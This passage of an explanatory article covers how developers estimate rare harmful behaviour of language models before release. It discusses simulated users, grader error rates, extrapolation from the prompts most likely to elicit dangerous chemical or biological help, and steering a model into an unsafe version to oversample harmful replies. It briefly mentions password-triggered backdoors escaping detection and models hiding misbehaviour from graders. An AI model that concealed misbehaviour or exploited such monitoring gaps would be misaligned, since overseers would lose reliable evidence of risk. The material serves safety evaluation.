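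The proposal depends on an assumption Laudy calls transportability. If the simulator's error is at most ε under a condition the evaluator has tested, its error under another condition is at most ε + δ, where δ is a penalty for extrapolating. Laudy expects δ to be small when the two conditions are similar and the simulator uses one mechanism for both, and large when the new condition is unlike anything the simulator has encountered. An unreleased model has no outcomes to compare with the simulator's predictions, so the error bound depends mostly on δ. Laudy warns that a simulator can predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about the unobserved ones.

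Even ε is a demanding standard when misbehavior is rare. For a yes-or-no outcome, ε is the error in the rate. The helpline's logged model misbehaves in only 29 of every 10,000 replies, so a simulator accurate to within one percentage point could be off by 100 per 10,000, more than three times that rate.

Laudy argues that this approach can validate average effects without assuming there are no hidden confounders. That seems too strong for the tests that use ordinary records, which compare simulated people with real people who received each treatment. If hidden traits influenced who received which treatment, a correct simulator could fail and a wrong one could pass. A randomized trial avoids this problem. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is a record of forecasts made before several past releases and checked afterward, which measures ε and δ together for changes of the usual size.

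According to Laudy, no simulator based on a language model has yet passed the full series of tests for a specific causal question. Passing them would still leave questions about individuals unanswered, for the same reason as in the two coin worlds.

### Simulated and live results at Nubank

The digital bank Nubank has compared simulated customers with real ones across several versions of a customer-service agent. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Two of its authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, Snowglobe.

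Nubank had already deployed all four versions of the agent, which answered questions about card deliveries. For each version, the researchers compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones, in which Snowglobe also generated the results of the agent's tool calls. GPT-4.1 mini graded every conversation on five yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent had failed to reissue a card properly. The researchers also tested a simpler simulator that prompted one language model to play the customer and another to supply tool results.

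| Share of checks failed | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% |
| Simpler simulator | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst of the four versions but swapped the middle two. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real results, compared with −0.09 for the simpler simulator. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.74 about 26% of the time, and a random ordering would do at least as well as Snowglobe's one time in six.

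The simulated rates were less accurate than the order. Both simulators missed the real failure rate by almost 6 percentage points on average. Snowglobe predicted that the failure rate would rise by 22.5 points from version 1 to version 2, but it rose by only 2.9. The researchers had configured Snowglobe with 4,000 other conversations with the same agent, so its prediction was not for an unseen system.

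Seven staff experts then read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with version 4, without knowing which were which or seeing the tool calls. They correctly identified 42 of the real conversations and 35 of the simulated ones. Simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. The experts judged only whether each conversation was real or simulated, and did not assess the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's grades.

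Nubank also used simulation to develop a successor agent that handled a wider range of card problems. In a live test against the old agent, the successor raised customer satisfaction by 36.69 points (95% interval 32.81 to 40.57). Satisfaction here is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would warn others against it. The share of sessions in which customers solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 4.90 percentage points.

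The researchers next tried 29 configurations of the successor, based on different language models, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose one, refined its prompt and tested it live. The refined version raised the self-service share by a further 8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69), with no significant change in satisfaction.

These improvements are real, but they do not validate the simulated rates. The simulations measured failures such as unnecessary transfers to staff, while the live tests measured satisfaction and self-service. Nubank also did not give customers the options it had rejected after simulation, so nobody knows whether those would have done worse. Simulation did let Nubank explore many options without exposing customers to them, and Alcobaça and colleagues present it as a way to choose candidates for live tests, which requires much less accuracy than estimating a risk.

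### Errors in the grader

Every rate also depends on the grader. If p is the true misbehavior rate, s is the share of bad replies that the grader catches, and f is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 10 of every 100,000 replies are bad, and the grader catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.01% of good replies. It will flag the 10 bad replies and about 10 good ones, so the measured rate will be about twice the true rate. If 1,000 of every 100,000 replies were bad, the same grader would flag about 1,010, overstating the rate by only about 1%.

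False alarms also distort comparisons. If a candidate halves the true rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000, the measured rate falls only from 20 to 15. If the candidate is no better but its style makes the grader wrongly flag 20 of every 100,000 good replies, the measured rate rises from 20 to 30.

An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

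But f, the share of good replies that the grader flags, is hard to measure precisely enough. If people check 10,000 good replies and find that the grader flagged none of them, f could still be as high as 0.03%, which is three times the true rate in this example. Having people read a sample of the flagged replies takes less work. If they confirm half, the evaluator can halve the measured rate.

This removes false alarms but does not reveal the bad replies the grader missed. If the grader missed 10 in every 100,000 replies, a person would have to read about 10,000 unflagged replies to find one. It would be quicker to read only the unflagged replies that the grader rated most suspicious, if the missed failures are among them. Even that search could fail if the model hides its misbehavior well.

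A forecast failure rate can match the rate measured after release even when both are too low. This can happen when the same frozen grader produces both rates and misses the same failures each time.

### What it means to find no failures

A simulation with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent replies is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

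(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05,  so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

After 10,000 replies without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per 10,000. After 700,000, the limit is about 4.3 per million, which would still allow up to about 4,300 failures a day in a service that produces a billion replies a day.

The bound assumes that the evaluator would recognize a failure, but it may not recognize a new kind of misbehavior. An audit may need several examples before it detects a pattern. If it needed ten, a behavior would have to occur about 2.2 times per 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least ten times in 700,000. OpenAI's preregistered threshold for detecting new misbehavior in ChatGPT was similar, at about 3 per 100,000. The audit of GPT-5.4 in use found no new type of misbehavior, but types rarer than this threshold could have gone undetected.

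A smaller sample can only support estimates of higher rates. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 public conversations to estimate rates as low as 0.001%, which is one flagged reply in the whole sample. With one flagged reply, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000.

All these limits apply to the simulated population. If users start to ask for something that never appears in the simulation, running it longer will not help. Even when the population is right, Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations (the chance is about 10%).

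### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Evaluators can learn about failures too rare to observe by measuring how close each prompt comes to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. Most prompts have a very low probability, so much of the risk comes from a few dangerous ones, and a larger service will receive more of these.

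Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the pattern in which −log(−log Q(n)) rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set and extend it to larger n.

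In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln Q(n) by the same amount. In this invented example, it halves each time:

| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A developer that sampled one reply to each of 1,000 test prompts would probably see no failures. By extrapolation, the worst of 100,000 prompts may produce a failure about one time in seven.

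Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using prompts another model had written that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but some errors were much larger, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the largest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fit.

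Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating replies. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key ingredient or term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This will not hold when attackers learn from failed attempts or ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. A forecast based on ten prompts also depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test set. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and a large service may need to extrapolate by many more.

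### Producing rare failures on purpose

Another approach is to make failures common in the test and then correct for this oversampling. It uses the same importance weights as off-policy evaluation, but the evaluator can choose the distribution the samples come from.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations as it writes. They sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. Suppose the original gives harmful replies 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe version 1 time in 5. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 1/2,000, the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator instead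 sampled 500 replies from the original, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

Weights like these become useless when two models differ at every word of a long reply. The researchers limit the problem by having the unsafe version write only the opening and the original finish the reply, so the ratio is exactly 1 for every word the original writes. They also mix the two models' word probabilities and use a small set of prompts to find the settings that should give the least noisy estimates.

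In tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across the experiments, weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. A single reply to each request was a poor guide to whether a model would ever comply. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply to each, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

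Rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but one paraphrase raised it to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

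The method fails if the unsafe version rarely writes the kind of harmful reply the original would write. If the original's typical failure is a subtly wrong dose and the unsafe version mostly gives blunt instructions for self-harm, the estimate will usually be too low, though it may look precise. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are hard to verify because the 10,000 ordinary samples used for comparison will usually contain no failures. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering, and left longer conversations to future work.

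Rare inputs raise a similar problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often very small language models produce a particular token when given random text. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The researchers used about 4.3 billion runs to measure them, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

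The best methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then weighted the results by how common those inputs were. These methods need to find an input that triggers the behavior, so if a model misbehaved only after a secret password, the search could easily miss the password and give an estimate of zero.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no such input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than searching for inputs. It treats the two parts as independent, but the procedure only ensures that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that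 this can bias the estimates when the activations do not follow a bell curve.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, which could apply the same principle to deployment simulation. Suppose 1% of the helpline's conversations mention medication, and the candidate fails in 1 of every 1,000 replies to them and almost never elsewhere. A random sample of 100,000 replies would contain about one failure. If half the sample came from conversations about medication, it would contain about 50, each with a weight of 1/50. However, the charity has to know which kinds of conversation are likely to produce failures, and old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger a failure involving a new tool.

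### From a rate to a risk

A misbehavior rate counts failures, but a release decision depends on the harm they do. In the simplest calculation, the evaluator adds up the expected harm from each kind of failure:

expected harm = Σ (number of replies × failure rate × severity)

Suppose one candidate for the helpline gives 40 rude replies and 1 dangerous dose per 100,000 replies, and another gives 10 rude replies and 3 dangerous doses. The second has the lower misbehavior rate, with 13 failures instead of 41. But the harm also depends on how much worse a dangerous dose is than a rude reply, which the trustees have to judge because logs and simulators can't measure it. If they consider it 100 times as bad, the second candidate does more than twice as much harm, scoring 310 compared with 140.

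Exposure depends on more than the number of replies. A wrong dose does less harm if a nurse checks it than if a user acts on it alone. Giving the assistant the power to order medicine would raise the risk even if its replies stayed the same.

The estimate also needs a range that accounts for errors in the simulation. Suppose the charity simulates 500,000 replies and finds 50 dangerous ones, or 10 per 100,000. It expects to send 2 million replies a year, so the forecast is 200 dangerous replies. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 150 to 260, which is below the trustees' limit of 300. But if the charity's past forecasts were sometimes wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, a more realistic range is about 50 to 790. Simulating ten times as many replies would narrow this only to about 60 to 655.

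Past errors are a reasonable starting point for this wider range, but a developer may have only a few, and one may be far larger than the rest, as OpenAI's error on calculator hacking was. A candidate with new tools or abilities could produce larger errors than any previous release.

For the most severe failures, the average matters less than the chance that one happens at all. With a failure rate of p, the chance of at least one failure in n independent replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, this is 63% over 10 million replies. To be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in a billion replies, a developer would need about 3 billion simulated replies without a failure, and a simulator and grader reliable enough to measure a rate that low. Decisions about such failures therefore also need other evidence. OpenAI uses simulation alongside targeted tests and red-teaming,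 in which people try to make a model misbehave.
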